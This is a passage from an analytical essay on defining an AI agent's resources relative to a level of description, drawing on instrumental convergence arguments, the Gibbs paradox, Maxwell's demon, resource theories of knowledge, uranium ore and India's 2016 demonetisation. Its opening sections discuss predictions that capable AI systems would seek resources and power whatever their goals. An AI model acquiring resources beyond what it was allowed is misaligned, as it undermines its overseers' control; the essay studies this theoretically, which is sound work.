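# Defining resources for an AI agent relative to a chosen level of description

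## What makes something a resource, and what a level of description is

In the theory of artificial agents, a resource is something an agent can possess that expands what it can bring about. The usual examples are energy, physical objects, money and computing power. Resources matter in AI safety because several well-known arguments predict that capable AI systems would try to gain them almost regardless of their goals. Testing such a prediction requires a way to identify resources, which normally starts from a description of the world that records some differences between situations and leaves out others. How much the results depend on the choice of description is an open question.

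A physicist could in principle describe a charged AA battery by the state of every atom inside the casing, on the order of 10²³ atoms. An electrician would measure about 1.5 volts across it. A shop would list it in its stock as one AA cell. All three descriptions are true, but they are useful for different questions.

The voltage indicates whether the battery will light a small torch, but not for how long, because a much larger D cell also reads 1.5 volts and holds several times the energy. The stock list shows whether the shop can fill an order for one battery, but not whether that battery will light the torch, since a flat one on the same shelf would have the same entry. With an enormous amount of computing time, one could work out the voltage and remaining charge from the atomic description, but not who owns the battery. A description that covers ownership has to include the shop, its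 records and the people who rely on them, not just the atoms inside the casing.

### Levels of description

A level of description is a choice of which differences between states of the world to record and which to ignore. Mathematically, it is a function f on the set Ω of fully detailed states, where f(ω) is the value recorded for state ω. States with the same value count as the same at that level, so f divides Ω into cells, one for each recorded value. This grouping is called coarse-graining. Physicists call a detailed state a microstate and a cell a macrostate.

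Under this definition, a level settles a question exactly when the answer is the same throughout every cell. Cells defined by voltage nearly settle whether the torch will light, but cells defined by stock entry do not. One level is coarser than another if its value follows from the other's value, as "charged" or "flat" follows from a reading in volts. Neither voltage nor stock entry follows from the other, so neither is coarser.

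Luciano Floridi gives a philosophical version of the idea in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008). An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, plus a statement of the feature it stands for, and a level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. In his wine example, a taster records colour, acidity and bouquet, a buyer records maker, vintage and price, and whoever runs the cellar records serving temperature and the quantity left. The taster's record cannot be translated into the buyer's. Other levels nest, as when a traffic light is red, amber or green at a coarse level and has a wavelength at a finer one. Each colour covers a band of wavelengths, which is coarse-graining in the sense above. For Floridi, choosing a level fixes which questions one can sensibly ask and, in principle, answer.

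He also imagines watching chess with a view only along the files, the columns that run from one player to the other. The viewer knows which pieces stand on each file but not how far up the board they are. A rook that moves along its file seems to stay still, and whether a move captures anything seems random. This apparent randomness arises because the view leaves out information that determines what happens next. A second view, along the ranks, restores that information.

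"Fully detailed" means detailed enough for the finest distinction anyone is going to draw, so Ω need not be the final truth about matter. *Resource theories of knowledge* (del Rio, Krämer and Renner, 2015) treats the set of states as a choice of language. It gives the example of someone who engineers molecules and models the nucleus as protons and neutrons, despite knowing that quarks exist.

Their paper also covers agents that do not know which state they face. Such an agent has a specification, the set of states that its knowledge leaves possible. Del Rio and colleagues count a target as reachable only if a single allowed operation leads there from every state in the specification. Suppose a battery holds between 0 and 9 units of charge and has an indicator light that comes on at 5 or more. With the light on, the specification is {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}. An agent with a 4-unit job can count on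 the battery, but an agent with a 7-unit job cannot, because the charge might be 5 or 6. If a gauge then narrows the set to {7, 8, 9}, every job that was within reach still is, which illustrates the paper's claim that "knowing more cannot hurt." The 7-unit job also comes within reach, although nobody has added any charge.

### Agents, goals and instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He does not specify the goal or how the system was built. Theorists usually represent the goal as a function that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

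The most common formal model of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state that depends only on the current state and the action taken, not on earlier states or actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

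Building an MDP starts with deciding what the states are. This choice, the state encoding, is a level of description, and a poor one can break the model. Suppose a chess encoding records each piece's file but not its rank. A viewer who remembered the opening position and the moves since could often work out a piece's rank, and so predict captures better than from the current state alone. This violates the MDP's requirement that the current state include everything in the history that helps predict what happens next.

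Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that agents would have several such tendencies, including acquiring resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its best-known statement in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because attaining them would raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations.

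Bostrom's sentence claims both that something would help an agent reach its goal and that the agent will go after it. David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes these claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is a fair objection to quick forecasts of what AI systems will do, but it doesn't challenge the first claim, which is the only one the notion of a resource requires.

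Taken together, the standard lists of resources mix levels of description. Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists money, energy and compute. Matter belongs to a physicist's description of the world, money to an economist's and compute to an engineer's. The thesis of instrumental convergence does not determine which level a list of resources should use.

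### When more options cannot hurt

Behind the claim that resources help almost any goal stands a very simple inequality. Let Π be the set of policies an agent can carry out now, and Π′ the set it could carry out with some additional resource. Let V(π) be the value, by the agent's own lights, of following policy π. Then:

if Π ⊆ Π′, the maximum of V over Π′ ≥ the maximum of V over Π.

Expanding the agent's set of policies from Π to Π′ cannot lower the best attainable value, because the best policy in Π is still available in Π′. Suppose the agent has two policies, worth 3 and 5. If a new battery adds a policy worth 4, the agent keeps using the one worth 5. If the battery instead adds a policy worth 8, the best attainable value rises from 5 to 8.

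Tarsney proves a more general version for agents whose goals are unknown. In his model, each situation offers a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the richer situation, though for some goals it will be indifferent. If the richer set extends the poorer one in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others does strictly better there, except for a set of goals with probability zero. He suggests that money, energy and compute might extend an agent's options in every direction, but concedes that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

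The result depends mostly on two conditions. The first is that the resource costs nothing to get. If the battery that lifts the best value from 5 to 8 costs 4, the agent ends up with 4, which is less than the 5 it could have had without the battery. The philosopher Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that the result is therefore uninteresting, since a cost-free ability is never a drawback by the definition of "cost-free". Tarsney answers that the result also implies something about costs, because an agent that strictly gains from extra options will give up or risk something to get them. With the numbers above, if an attempt to get the battery fails with probability p and failure is worth 0, the attempt is worthwhile whenever 8(1 − p) > 5, which means p below 3/8. One could argue on Tarsney's behalf that this is not trivial, though it does show how much the acceptable risk depends on the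 size of the gain.

The other condition is that nobody reacts, because the inequality uses the same V on both sides. If a rival notices the agent stocking up and moves against it, a policy once worth 5 may now be worth 2, and the larger set of policies can have the lower maximum. Bostrom allows for both problems. He writes that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may find that more of them are not worth the effort, and that competition among agents of similar power complicates the reasons for expansion in ways that theorists do not fully understand.

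Even when both conditions hold, the inequality does not apply to most real choices, because they open some options and close others, so neither set of options contains the other. Tarsney's example is easiest to see with three outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two with probability 1/2 each. A boost lets it raise any one outcome to probability 3/5 and leaves the other two with 1/5 each. For an agent that wants only to avoid one outcome (utilities 0, 1, 1), the veto is worth 1 and the boost 4/5. For an agent that wants only one outcome (utilities 1, 0, 0), the veto is worth 1/2 and the boost 3/5. We therefore can't say which is the greater resource without knowing something about the agent's goals.

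### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Few would dispute that resources depend on an agent's goals and abilities. Bostrom notes that the value of resources depends on their uses, which depend in turn on the available technology. A charged battery, for example, is of little use to an agent that has no device to power. The logician Giorgi Japaridze builds this dependence into his definition in *On resources and tasks* (2013), where a resource is whatever can carry out a task for its owner. On his account, money has value only through the things its owner can convert it into.

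The claim that resources depend on the description used is a separate one. Testing it requires holding the goals and abilities fixed and changing only which differences get recorded. Japaridze gives a small example. One program stores any number its owner gives it, and another computes the factorial of the stored number. At that level of description, the owner of both can have any factorial on request. At a lower level, each program may turn out to need a block of working memory, when there is only one block and it cannot serve both. An agent that plans with the coarse description then counts a resource that is absent from the finer one.

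The coarse description of the factorial machine seems to have been wrong, since the machine either could produce the factorial or could not. But the coarse description of the battery with the gauge ("5 or more") was true, and the agent still could not rely on the battery for a 7-unit job. Del Rio and colleagues separate claims about descriptions from claims about abilities by defining a resource theory as a pair, a space of specifications and a set of allowed operations, so two agents can share every operation and differ only in what they can specify. One could instead count reading a gauge as an ability like any other, and treat the claim about descriptions as part of the claim about abilities. It also matters whose description is used. It may be the agent's own, or that of a researcher who codes the states before computing a measure such as Alexander Turner's POWER (the average value an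 optimal agent can obtain from a state, over many possible goals) or an impact measure (a penalty for changing the world or other agents' options).

The third claim, that no description is better than any other, does not follow from the second. Floridi defends a plurality of levels but denies that they are all equally good. He argues that people can compare levels by how well they cohere with one another, how fully they use the same data, and how well they meet the demands of explanation and prediction. For someone who wants to light a torch, the voltage is a better record than the stock list. A coarser description can be better than the finest one when the extra detail takes too much work to record, as it would if a shop tracked its batteries atom by atom. Bostrom points out that an agent may prefer to know less when the knowledge takes a lot of storage and processing, which the result that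 knowing more cannot hurt leaves out.

So resources might well depend on the description, and some descriptions might still be better than others for a given purpose, or even for most purposes. The eight cases below, from a box of gas to evolved electronic circuits, test both whether resources depend on the description and whether all descriptions are equally good.

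## Two gases in a divided box: usable energy depends on what an agent can tell apart

A removable wall divides a box into two equal halves. Each half holds N particles of gas at the same pressure, and the surrounding room keeps the temperature constant. When someone pulls the wall out, the particles spread until each is equally likely to be in either half. According to standard thermodynamics, removing the wall reduces the usable energy if the two gases were different, but not if they were the same. J. Willard Gibbs discussed this difference in the 1870s, and physicists call it the Gibbs paradox. It is a good first case because energy appears on most lists of resources and physicists know how to measure it.

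### The entropy of mixing

Entropy measures how many microstates belong to a macrostate. In Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, W is that number and k is a constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Suppose helium fills the left half of the box and neon fills the right. Removing the wall doubles the space open to each of the 2N particles, so W grows by a factor of 2^(2N), and the entropy rises by

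ΔS = k ln 2^(2N) = 2Nk ln 2.

Now suppose helium fills both halves. The particles move between the halves just as much, but a macrostate that records only the kind of gas, its amount, its volume and its energy is the same before and after the wall is removed. Sliding the wall back in restores the original macrostate, so the entropy hasn't changed.

Removing the wall lets the particles wander through the whole box in both cases, yet it adds 2Nk ln 2 to the entropy when the gases differ and nothing when they are the same. Zhang (2026), in *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle*, explains the difference by counting what an agent doesn't know. With helium on both sides, nobody knows which of the 2N particles started on the left. There are (2N)!/(N!)² possibilities, and for large N the logarithm of that number is very close to 2N ln 2. Removing the wall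 makes the agent less certain where each particle is, but it also makes the unknown starting sides irrelevant, and the two changes cancel. With helium and neon, the agent already knew which particles started on each side, so only the increase in uncertainty remains.

Gibbs found it striking that the entropy gain does not depend on how different the gases are. Mixing two different gases adds 2Nk ln 2 however similar they are, but the gain is zero if they are identical. The two gases might even behave identically inside the box and differ only in some other environment. Every atom could then follow the same path as in a box of one gas, yet entropy would rise only in the box with two gases.

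### How a membrane turns mixing into work

With one mole of each gas at 298 K (about room temperature), Nk equals the gas constant R, 8.314 joules per kelvin. The entropy gain is 2R ln 2, about 11.5 joules per kelvin, and the most work an agent could get from the mixing is

W = TΔS = 2 × 8.314 × 298 × 0.693 ≈ 3,430 joules.

That is about 3.4 kJ, enough to lift a 10 kg weight roughly 35 metres. To collect this work, an agent needs a device that responds to the difference between the gases, because simply pulling out the wall lifts nothing.

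The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1992) describes such a device in *The Gibbs Paradox*. It contains two kinds of argon, A1 on the left and A2 on the right, which are alike except that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element, Whifnium, and A1 doesn't. A movable Whifnium piston stands beside the wall between them. When someone removes the wall, A2 seeps through the piston until its pressure is the same on both faces, so it exerts no net force on the piston. A1 cannot get through, so it pushes the piston to the right. As A1 slowly expands from half the box to the whole box, it does RT ln 2 of work, about 1.7 kJ. A second piston, made of an element that lets A1 through and stops A2, moves to the left and supplies the other 1.7 kJ.

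The work comes entirely from heat that flows in from the room, since an ideal gas at constant temperature has the same internal energy before and after. The separated gases make it possible to use that heat to lift a weight. Physicists keep track of this with the free energy, F = E − TS, where E is the internal energy. Mixing leaves E unchanged and lowers F by 3.4 kJ. Omohundro's list of resources includes free energy rather than energy, and free energy contains S, which depends on how someone has defined the macrostates.

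### An agent that cannot tell the gases apart

Before anyone discovers Whifnium, the chemists in Jaynes's story know of only one kind of argon and cannot deliberately fill a bottle with pure A1. If by luck one half of a box held A1 and the other A2, their instruments would read the same before and after the gases mixed. The chemists would say that the entropy had not changed, which would be consistent with every measurement they could make. They could not extract the 3.4 kJ, and they would not notice that mixing had removed the chance to do so.

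Their successors, who have both pistons, assign an entropy increase of 11.5 joules per kelvin to what may be the same motion of the same atoms. Jaynes argues that neither group is wrong. Entropy measures the size of a class of microstates, and the two groups have put the same microstate into different classes. Something close to this happened when isotopes were discovered.

The disagreement shows when someone with the pistons mixes the gases in front of an observer who can't tell them apart. That observer sees the argon start and finish in the same condition while 3.4 kJ of heat from the room turns entirely into work, which looks like a violation of the second law. The informed observer sees the argon's entropy rise by as much as the room's falls. Jaynes concludes that the second law holds only relative to a chosen set of variables, in the sense that nobody can reliably lower the entropy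 by manipulating only those variables. An apparent violation is a sign that somebody is manipulating a variable outside the set.

The informed observer could also miss usable energy. Suppose A2 is really two kinds of argon in equal amounts, separated by another wall in the right half of the box. Mixing all three gases can then yield 3RT ln 2 of work, about 5.2 kJ, and an agent with only the first two pistons misses 1.7 kJ without knowing it. The figure of 3.4 kJ therefore also depends on a list of variables, and Jaynes sees no reason to expect any such list to be final.

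It does not follow that a longer list is always more useful. Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, point out that an electron microscope would show no two fat droplets in milk to be exactly alike, yet physicists can model most of milk's large-scale behaviour as if they were. An agent that treated each droplet as its own substance would assign stirred milk a large entropy of mixing, with no membrane that could make use of it. Tseng and Caticha also give the rule that connects the levels. If someone sorts microstates into groups g with probabilities P(g), then

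S(microstates) = S(groups) + Σ P(g) × S(within g).

The fine entropy is the coarse entropy plus the average uncertainty that remains inside a group. On their view, a gas has an entropy only relative to two descriptions, the one the agent has and the more detailed one it lacks.

Jaynes's story has a weakness, though, as a test of whether resources depend on descriptions. His later chemists know more than the earlier ones, but they also have two more pistons, and Jaynes himself attributes their greater knowledge to greater control. A sceptic can reply that the early chemists lacked equipment, like someone with a charged battery but no torch.

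### Newer results on the ignorant agent

Part of the trouble is that "cannot tell the gases apart" can mean several things. Bhattacharjee, Ray and Šafránek (2025), in *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems*, define an observer as a coarse-graining, fixed by what the observer's measurements can separate. If macrostate i has probability p(i) and contains V(i) distinct quantum states, the observer's entropy, in units of k, is

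S = −Σ p(i) ln p(i) + Σ p(i) ln V(i).

The first sum is the uncertainty about which macrostate the system is in, and the second is the uncertainty that remains inside it.

They then compare four observers of a box of blue and red particles. Rick can count the particles of each colour on each side. Three versions of Morty can count the particles on each side but cannot see colour. One knows how many blue particles there are in total, another knows only that two colours exist, and the last has never heard of colours. When N blue particles on the left mix with N red ones on the right, the entropy Rick assigns rises by 2N ln 2, while the entropy each Morty assigns stays the same. The Morty who has never heard of colours assigns the gas a lower entropy than the other two do, but the difference is constant, and all three extract the same amount of work. The proof for him assumes that a particle's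 energy does not depend on its colour, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede is false for many systems.

So in this model, learning that there are two gases yields no extra usable energy without an instrument that responds to the difference. Rick's advantage is somewhat smaller than in Jaynes's box because the system is isolated and can't draw heat from its surroundings. For an ideal gas, the advantage is about 0.8 TΔS, where T is a temperature calculated from the observer's entropy, not measured with a thermometer.

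Zhang makes a stronger claim for knowledge, arguing that even if the two gases are identical, an agent that knows which side each particle started on could extract work with a membrane that lets through only the particles from one side. Classical physics allows such a membrane in principle, because each particle has some feature or history that sets it apart. But the membrane would have to respond to that feature, so once again a device lifts the weight. Jaynes notes that if the particles really are identical, only someone who had followed a particle's whole path could say where it came from.

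Quantum mechanics changes the result more drastically. In *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020) model a box of d cells with n particles on each side. The two gases differ only in spin, which has two possible values. The informed agent can use both position and spin, while the ignorant agent can use only position. In the quantum model, the ignorant agent gets almost as much usable energy from mixing a large, thin gas as the informed agent does, whereas classically it gets essentially none.

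The reason is that when two identical particles swap both positions and spins, their joint state must stay the same (for bosons) or only change sign (for fermions). This ties the symmetry of their positions to the symmetry of their spins, so an agent that works only on positions can still learn something about the spins. Take two bosons with opposite spins, one in each of two cells. Half the time their positions form a symmetric combination, and half the time an antisymmetric one. A beam splitter, which mixes the two cells evenly, sends a symmetric pair into the same cell and an antisymmetric pair into different cells. The agent can then tell which combination it had by counting the particles in each cell, without measuring a spin.

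With only one particle on each side, the ignorant agent gets no more work from different bosons than from identical ones. With many particles, it gets much more. If there are n particles on each side and d is much larger than n², the ignorant agent gets only about (½ ln n + 0.6) kT less work than the informed one. For 1,000 particles on each side, it gets roughly 1,382 kT instead of 1,386 kT.

This is a theoretical result about what the best possible procedure could achieve. Yadin and colleagues say that building the required machinery may be as hard as building a universal quantum computer. An agent that can only count the particles in each cell gets no usable energy, as in the classical case. This also explains why Yadin's ignorant agent does so much better than the Mortys. None of them can see the label that separates the gases, but Yadin's agent can do more than count the particles on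 each side, which is all the Mortys can do.

Piccolini, Karczewski and colleagues (2026) generalise this point in a recent review in *Colloquium*. They explain that whether two identical particles count as indistinguishable depends on the detectors as well as the particles. If only one of the particles can be in the region a detector covers, a physicist can treat them as two different objects. If both particles can reach both detectors, the physicist may no longer be able to do so, and the resulting interference has its own uses. The review therefore treats indistinguishability as a resource whose value depends on the task.

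### Is entropy objective?

Many physicists dislike the idea that entropy depends on an observer. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) asks how the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one could depend on what anyone believes, especially when people's beliefs conflict. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, the view that entropy is just ignorance implies that an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. *On the general equation of motion of quantum thermodynamics* gives the example of a charged battery, from which anyone can draw work without knowing its actual state.

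The work a technician gets from the box depends on which piston is fitted, whatever the technician believes about it. If the technician fits a Whifnium piston but thinks it is steel, the piston still moves and lifts the weight when the wall comes out. A steel piston lifts nothing, even if the technician thinks it is Whifnium. These are good objections to the view that entropy is a matter of belief. Jaynes invites them by calling entropy "anthropomorphic", but his calculation is about pistons. He compares it to fishing, where the size of the catch is an objective fact even though it depends on how much the angler knows about fish. The angler's knowledge affects the catch by changing where the angler casts the line.

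The philosopher Wayne Myrvold offers a definition that keeps the relativity and drops the beliefs. Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔ^cs*, starts with a class M of possible manipulations. For each manipulation in M that takes the system from state a to state b, one adds up Q/T, the heat drawn from each reservoir divided by its temperature. The entropy difference relative to M is the least upper bound of those sums:

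S_M(a → b) = l.u.b. Σ Q/T.

The largest sum for mixing the two moles is 11.5 joules per kelvin if M includes both of Jaynes's pistons, and zero if M includes only ordinary pistons and the removable wall. Someone has to choose M, but that choice then determines the sum. M can include manipulations that people can't carry out. Myrvold gives the example of climate scientists, who vary volcanic emissions in their models to see what effect the emissions have.

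Textbooks usually treat entropy as a property of the gas, which is harmless as long as everyone has similar instruments. *The thermodynamic meaning of negative entropy* (2010) makes this assumption explicit with a "standard observer", who knows a fixed set of large-scale quantities and as little as possible about anything else. If an agent has unusual instruments, treating entropy this way is misleading, because the usable energy calculated from the standard entropy may be far from what that agent can extract.

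Letting M contain every manipulation that physics allows is not a good way to avoid the choice, because an agent with that much control could steer particles one at a time and so do things that ordinary thermodynamics rules out. Physicists have worried about such an agent since the nineteenth century.

### Maxwell's demon and the cost of its information

James Clerk Maxwell imagined a box of gas with a small door in its dividing wall and a being, later called Maxwell's demon, that knows the position and velocity of every particle. The demon opens the door to let fast particles move to the right and slow ones to the left. The right side becomes hot and the left side cold, and the demon gets work by letting the hot side expand. A second agent, who knows only the gas's volume, temperature and pressure, can open and close the same door but doesn't know when to do so to sort the particles.

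Del Rio and colleagues use the demon as their opening example for this reason. The two agents have the same abilities and differ only in the descriptions they use, a comparison that Jaynes's story of the pistons could not provide.

However, keeping track of the particles fills the demon's memory, which it must clear before beginning another round. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of work, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 298 K. *Fundamental work cost of quantum processes* (2017) concludes that erasure uses up whatever work the demon gained. To check this with the gases in the box, suppose a demon sorts the two mixed moles back into their halves and records one bit for each particle, "A1" or "A2". Erasing these bits, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in total, takes at least 3.4 kJ, which is exactly the maximum work an agent with both pistons can extract from the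 sorted gases.

Over a full cycle, then, the demon gains no net work. *Fundamental work cost of quantum processes* concludes that the gas's value still depends on the agent, since its entropy is zero relative to the demon's memory and the usual amount for the other agent. *Quantum Coarse-Graining* (2016) likewise treats the entropy of information and the entropy of heat in the same way. On this view, a blank memory is itself a resource, because the agent can store a record in it and then use that record. An agent that starts with a blank memory, or with a record that someone else supplied the work for, can do something that its rival can't.

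An agent can sometimes use hidden detail without spending separate energy on measurement. In the quantum procedure of Yadin and colleagues, the machinery responds to the symmetry of the positions without anyone measuring it.

### What an agent can reach from what it knows

To compare the demon with its less informed rival in a single theory, del Rio and colleagues describe each agent by its specification, which lists the possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Statistical physicists usually assume that the rival considers every microstate compatible with its readings equally likely. Del Rio and colleagues object that the results then hold only for agents that share this assumption, whereas results derived from a specification hold for any agent with the same information.

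An allowed transformation f acts on each state separately. For a specification V, f(V) is the set of all states to which f could lead from some state in V. The test that the battery with the indicator light had to pass can then be written as

V reaches W if f(V) lies within W, for some allowed f.

The result only has to lie within W because an agent may always forget details. In the paper's example, an operation that turns fish into parrots also turns fish into birds. An agent may also perform allowed transformations in sequence, so if V reaches W and W reaches Z, then V reaches Z.

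The proof that knowing more cannot hurt is short. Suppose f takes V into Z, and the agent then learns that the state is also in W. The state must now be in V ∩ W, which is part of V, so f(V ∩ W) is part of f(V) and also lies within Z. The agent can therefore still use f to reach Z. The proof assumes that the new information is true and requires no resources, and Landauer's principle bears on the second assumption.

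A specification is a free resource if Ω, the set of all states, reaches it, meaning an agent can bring it about without knowing anything about the starting state. The empty set does not count as a specification because it would represent contradictory beliefs, and since it is a subset of every set, an agent with such beliefs could "reach" anything.

### One particle, two pistons and a weight

A small machine shows how this works. A single gas particle is in the left or right half of a cylinder, and a weight is down or up. There are five states:

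- L0 and R0: the particle is on the left or right, and the weight is down;
- L1 and R1: the particle is on the left or right, and the weight is up;
- J: the machine has jammed for good.

The agent has two pistons. The left piston turns L0 into L1 and R0 into J. The right piston turns R0 into R1 and L0 into J. Neither piston changes the other three states. The agent wants the weight to be up, which is the specification {L1, R1}.

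An agent that knows the particle is on the left has the specification {L0}. The left piston takes this to {L1}, which lies within {L1, R1}, so the agent can lift the weight. An agent whose description records only that the weight is down has the specification {L0, R0}. The left piston takes this to {L1, J} and the right piston takes it to {J, R1}. Neither result lies within {L1, R1}. Using one piston after the other doesn't help, because the machine jams if the first choice is wrong.

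Both agents have the same particle, pistons and goal. They differ only in how they describe the system, and that determines whether each can count on the machine to lift the weight. At least for agents that insist on certainty, this answers the sceptic's objection that Jaynes's early chemists just lacked equipment.

From Ω, either piston leads to {L1, R1, J}, so any agent can ensure that the weight is up or the machine is jammed. That guarantee isn't worth having, and no agent can ensure more without knowing something about the starting state.

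The coarse description puts the agent at a disadvantage here because a wrong guess is irreversible. If the wrong piston did nothing instead of jamming the machine, the agent could use the left piston and then the right one to lift the weight from either starting state, so knowing the particle's side would not help.

Or suppose the machine had a third control that detected the particle's side and worked the correct piston automatically. It would turn L0 into L1 and R0 into R1, so {L0, R0} would reach {L1, R1}. The agent would not need to know where the particle was, because the control would respond to the difference itself. The same is true for the technician with the unrecognised Whifnium piston, and for anyone who connects a charged battery to a torch, since connecting the terminals works for every microstate that counts as "charged".

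The definition requires a guaranteed result, so the coarse description makes the machine useless for lifting the weight. But if both sides are equally likely, an agent with the specification {L0, R0} has an even chance of lifting the weight with either piston. If the agent values a lifted weight at 1 and everything else at 0, the machine has an expected value of 1/2, so by that standard the coarse description halves its value. The definition also leaves many specifications unranked. For example, neither {L0} nor {R0} reaches the other, and comparing them on one scale would require something like a currency.

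### Translating between a coarse and a fine description

Del Rio and colleagues relate two descriptions through a pair of maps, e and h. The coarse description of the machine has three states: "down", "up" and "jammed". The map e translates a coarse specification into the equivalent fine one, so e({down}) = {L0, R0} and e({up}) = {L1, R1}. The map h goes the other way and drops the detail, so h({L0}) = {down}. A fine specification Z lies within e(V) exactly when h(Z) lies within V.

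Translating from coarse to fine and back changes nothing, but translating from fine to coarse and back loses information, because e(h({L0})) = {L0, R0}. Del Rio and colleagues call this second round trip a lumping. It groups all the states that are indistinguishable in the coarse description, as when a zoologist replaces "jaguar" with "some member of the cat family".

We can use the same maps to describe an operation at the coarse level by translating into the fine description, applying f, and translating back. For the left piston, {down} becomes {L0, R0}, then {L1, J}, then {up, jammed}. For the right piston, it becomes {L0, R0}, then {J, R1}, then {up, jammed}. The two pistons are therefore the same operation at the coarse level. This description is accurate, since using a piston does lead to one of those two outcomes. But an agent relying on it has no reason to prefer either piston, even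 though the correct choice would guarantee success.

An agent that knows the fine vocabulary but hasn't looked at the particle also has the specification {L0, R0}, so it is no better off until new information arrives. Suppose the machine has a release that lowers the weight and leaves the particle on the same side. Both agents try the left piston and see the weight go up. The agent that uses the fine description works out that the particle must be on the left, because otherwise the machine would have jammed. After the release its specification is {L0}, and it can lift the weight every time from then on. The agent that keeps only the coarse record writes down "up", then "down" after the release. Its specification is again {L0, R0}, so as far as it can tell, every further attempt risks jamming the machine.

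## Ore in the ground and money in an account

The particle in the cylinder could lift a weight for one agent but not for another, although the particle itself was the same. The economist Erich Zimmermann viewed natural resources similarly in *World Resources and Industries* (1933). He called what nature contains before anyone has a use for it "neutral stuff". The stuff becomes a resource once people want something it can provide and are able to get it. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology counts his definition of resources, "the environment in the service of man", among the earliest and best known. Economists call his theory functional because it defines a resource by what it does for people, which means a material can stop being a resource without changing.

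### Uranium before and after fission

Zimmermann's book came out five years before the discovery of nuclear fission, which gave uranium ore a new use. In 1935, the owner of a deposit with 1 kg of uranium in each tonne of rock could sell the uranium to makers of yellow-green glass and pottery glazes. The traces of radium in the ore were worth more, because hospitals used radium to treat cancer.

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which comes to 7 g in each tonne of this ore. Splitting every nucleus in a gram of uranium-235 releases about 8.2 × 10¹⁰ joules, so the tonne holds

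7 × 8.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 5.7 × 10¹¹ joules,

roughly what 20 tonnes of coal release when they burn. This was as true in 1935 as it was in 1955. If nobody mined the deposit in those twenty years, radioactive decay removed about one atom of uranium-235 in fifty million, and otherwise the ore stayed as it was.

Uranium ore became a fuel because of changes in knowledge, technique and demand, not in the ore itself. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that uranium nuclei had split. In the spring of 1939, physicists could explain fission but couldn't yet get useful power from it. The technique came with the first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942. Demand was also necessary, and it came first from governments that wanted bombs and then from power companies that wanted fuel.

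A record of the deposit alone, however detailed, would be practically the same in 1935 and 1955, so it is not enough to determine whether the ore is a fuel. The record would also have to cover people. But people's goals and abilities changed between those years, so testing the effect of the description alone requires holding the reactors and the demand for power fixed.

About two billion years ago, a natural chain reaction used up part of the uranium-235 in the Oklo deposit in Gabon. In some samples, only 0.44 per cent of the uranium is uranium-235, compared with the usual 0.72 per cent. A buyer who recorded only kilograms of uranium and assumed the usual proportion would overestimate the uranium-235 in those samples by more than 60 per cent. This coarse description leaves out a difference that matters to an agent with a reactor but would not matter to a glassmaker.

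*Resourcification* goes further than Zimmermann by rejecting the idea that resources have fixed, essential qualities and treating resources as the result of social processes. This seems too strong for uranium. People had to discover fission and want power from it before uranium became a resource for that purpose, but no social process could have made lead sustain a chain reaction. The idea fits money much better, because very different objects can serve as money.

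### One balance in several forms

Someone in India with ₹1,000 might hold it as a banknote, a hundred ten-rupee coins or an entry in a bank's database. On 8 November 2016, the government announced that the existing ₹500 and ₹1,000 notes would stop being legal tender the next day. According to the annual report of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, these notes made up nearly 86 per cent of the value of all notes in circulation. They made up only about 24 per cent of the number of notes, based on the bank's figures for March 2016. Both percentages exclude bank deposits, so the notes' share of all money by value was smaller.

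The old notes lost their uses in stages. Shopkeepers could refuse them, but people could still deposit them in a bank account until 30 December. India's Ministry of Finance (2016) then announced that the central bank's liability for the notes would end, with extra time for citizens who had been abroad. After that, anyone who held, transferred or received them would face a fine of ₹10,000 or five times their face value, whichever was higher. A bundle of 100 old ₹1,000 notes, worth ₹100,000 in early November, could bring its owner a ₹500,000 fine a few months later.

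According to Udayavani's newspaper report *99.3% of demonetised currency returned to banks* (2018), people returned 99.3 per cent of the old notes by value, and the Reserve Bank shredded them. People who had deposited their notes in time kept their balances even though the notes no longer existed. The old notes that people still had, about ₹100 billion in total, were no longer worth anything.

Ordinary speakers do not agree on whether defunct banknotes are still money. In *Money on My Mind*, Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025) told participants stories, including one in which American society collapses and people start to trade with shells or cigarettes. Participants reliably called the shells and cigarettes money only while people were using them as currency. Some fully accepted that defunct banknotes were money, and others fully rejected it. These results are evidence about how people use the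 word, and they do not make a defunct note any more useful to its owner.

### Status or incentives

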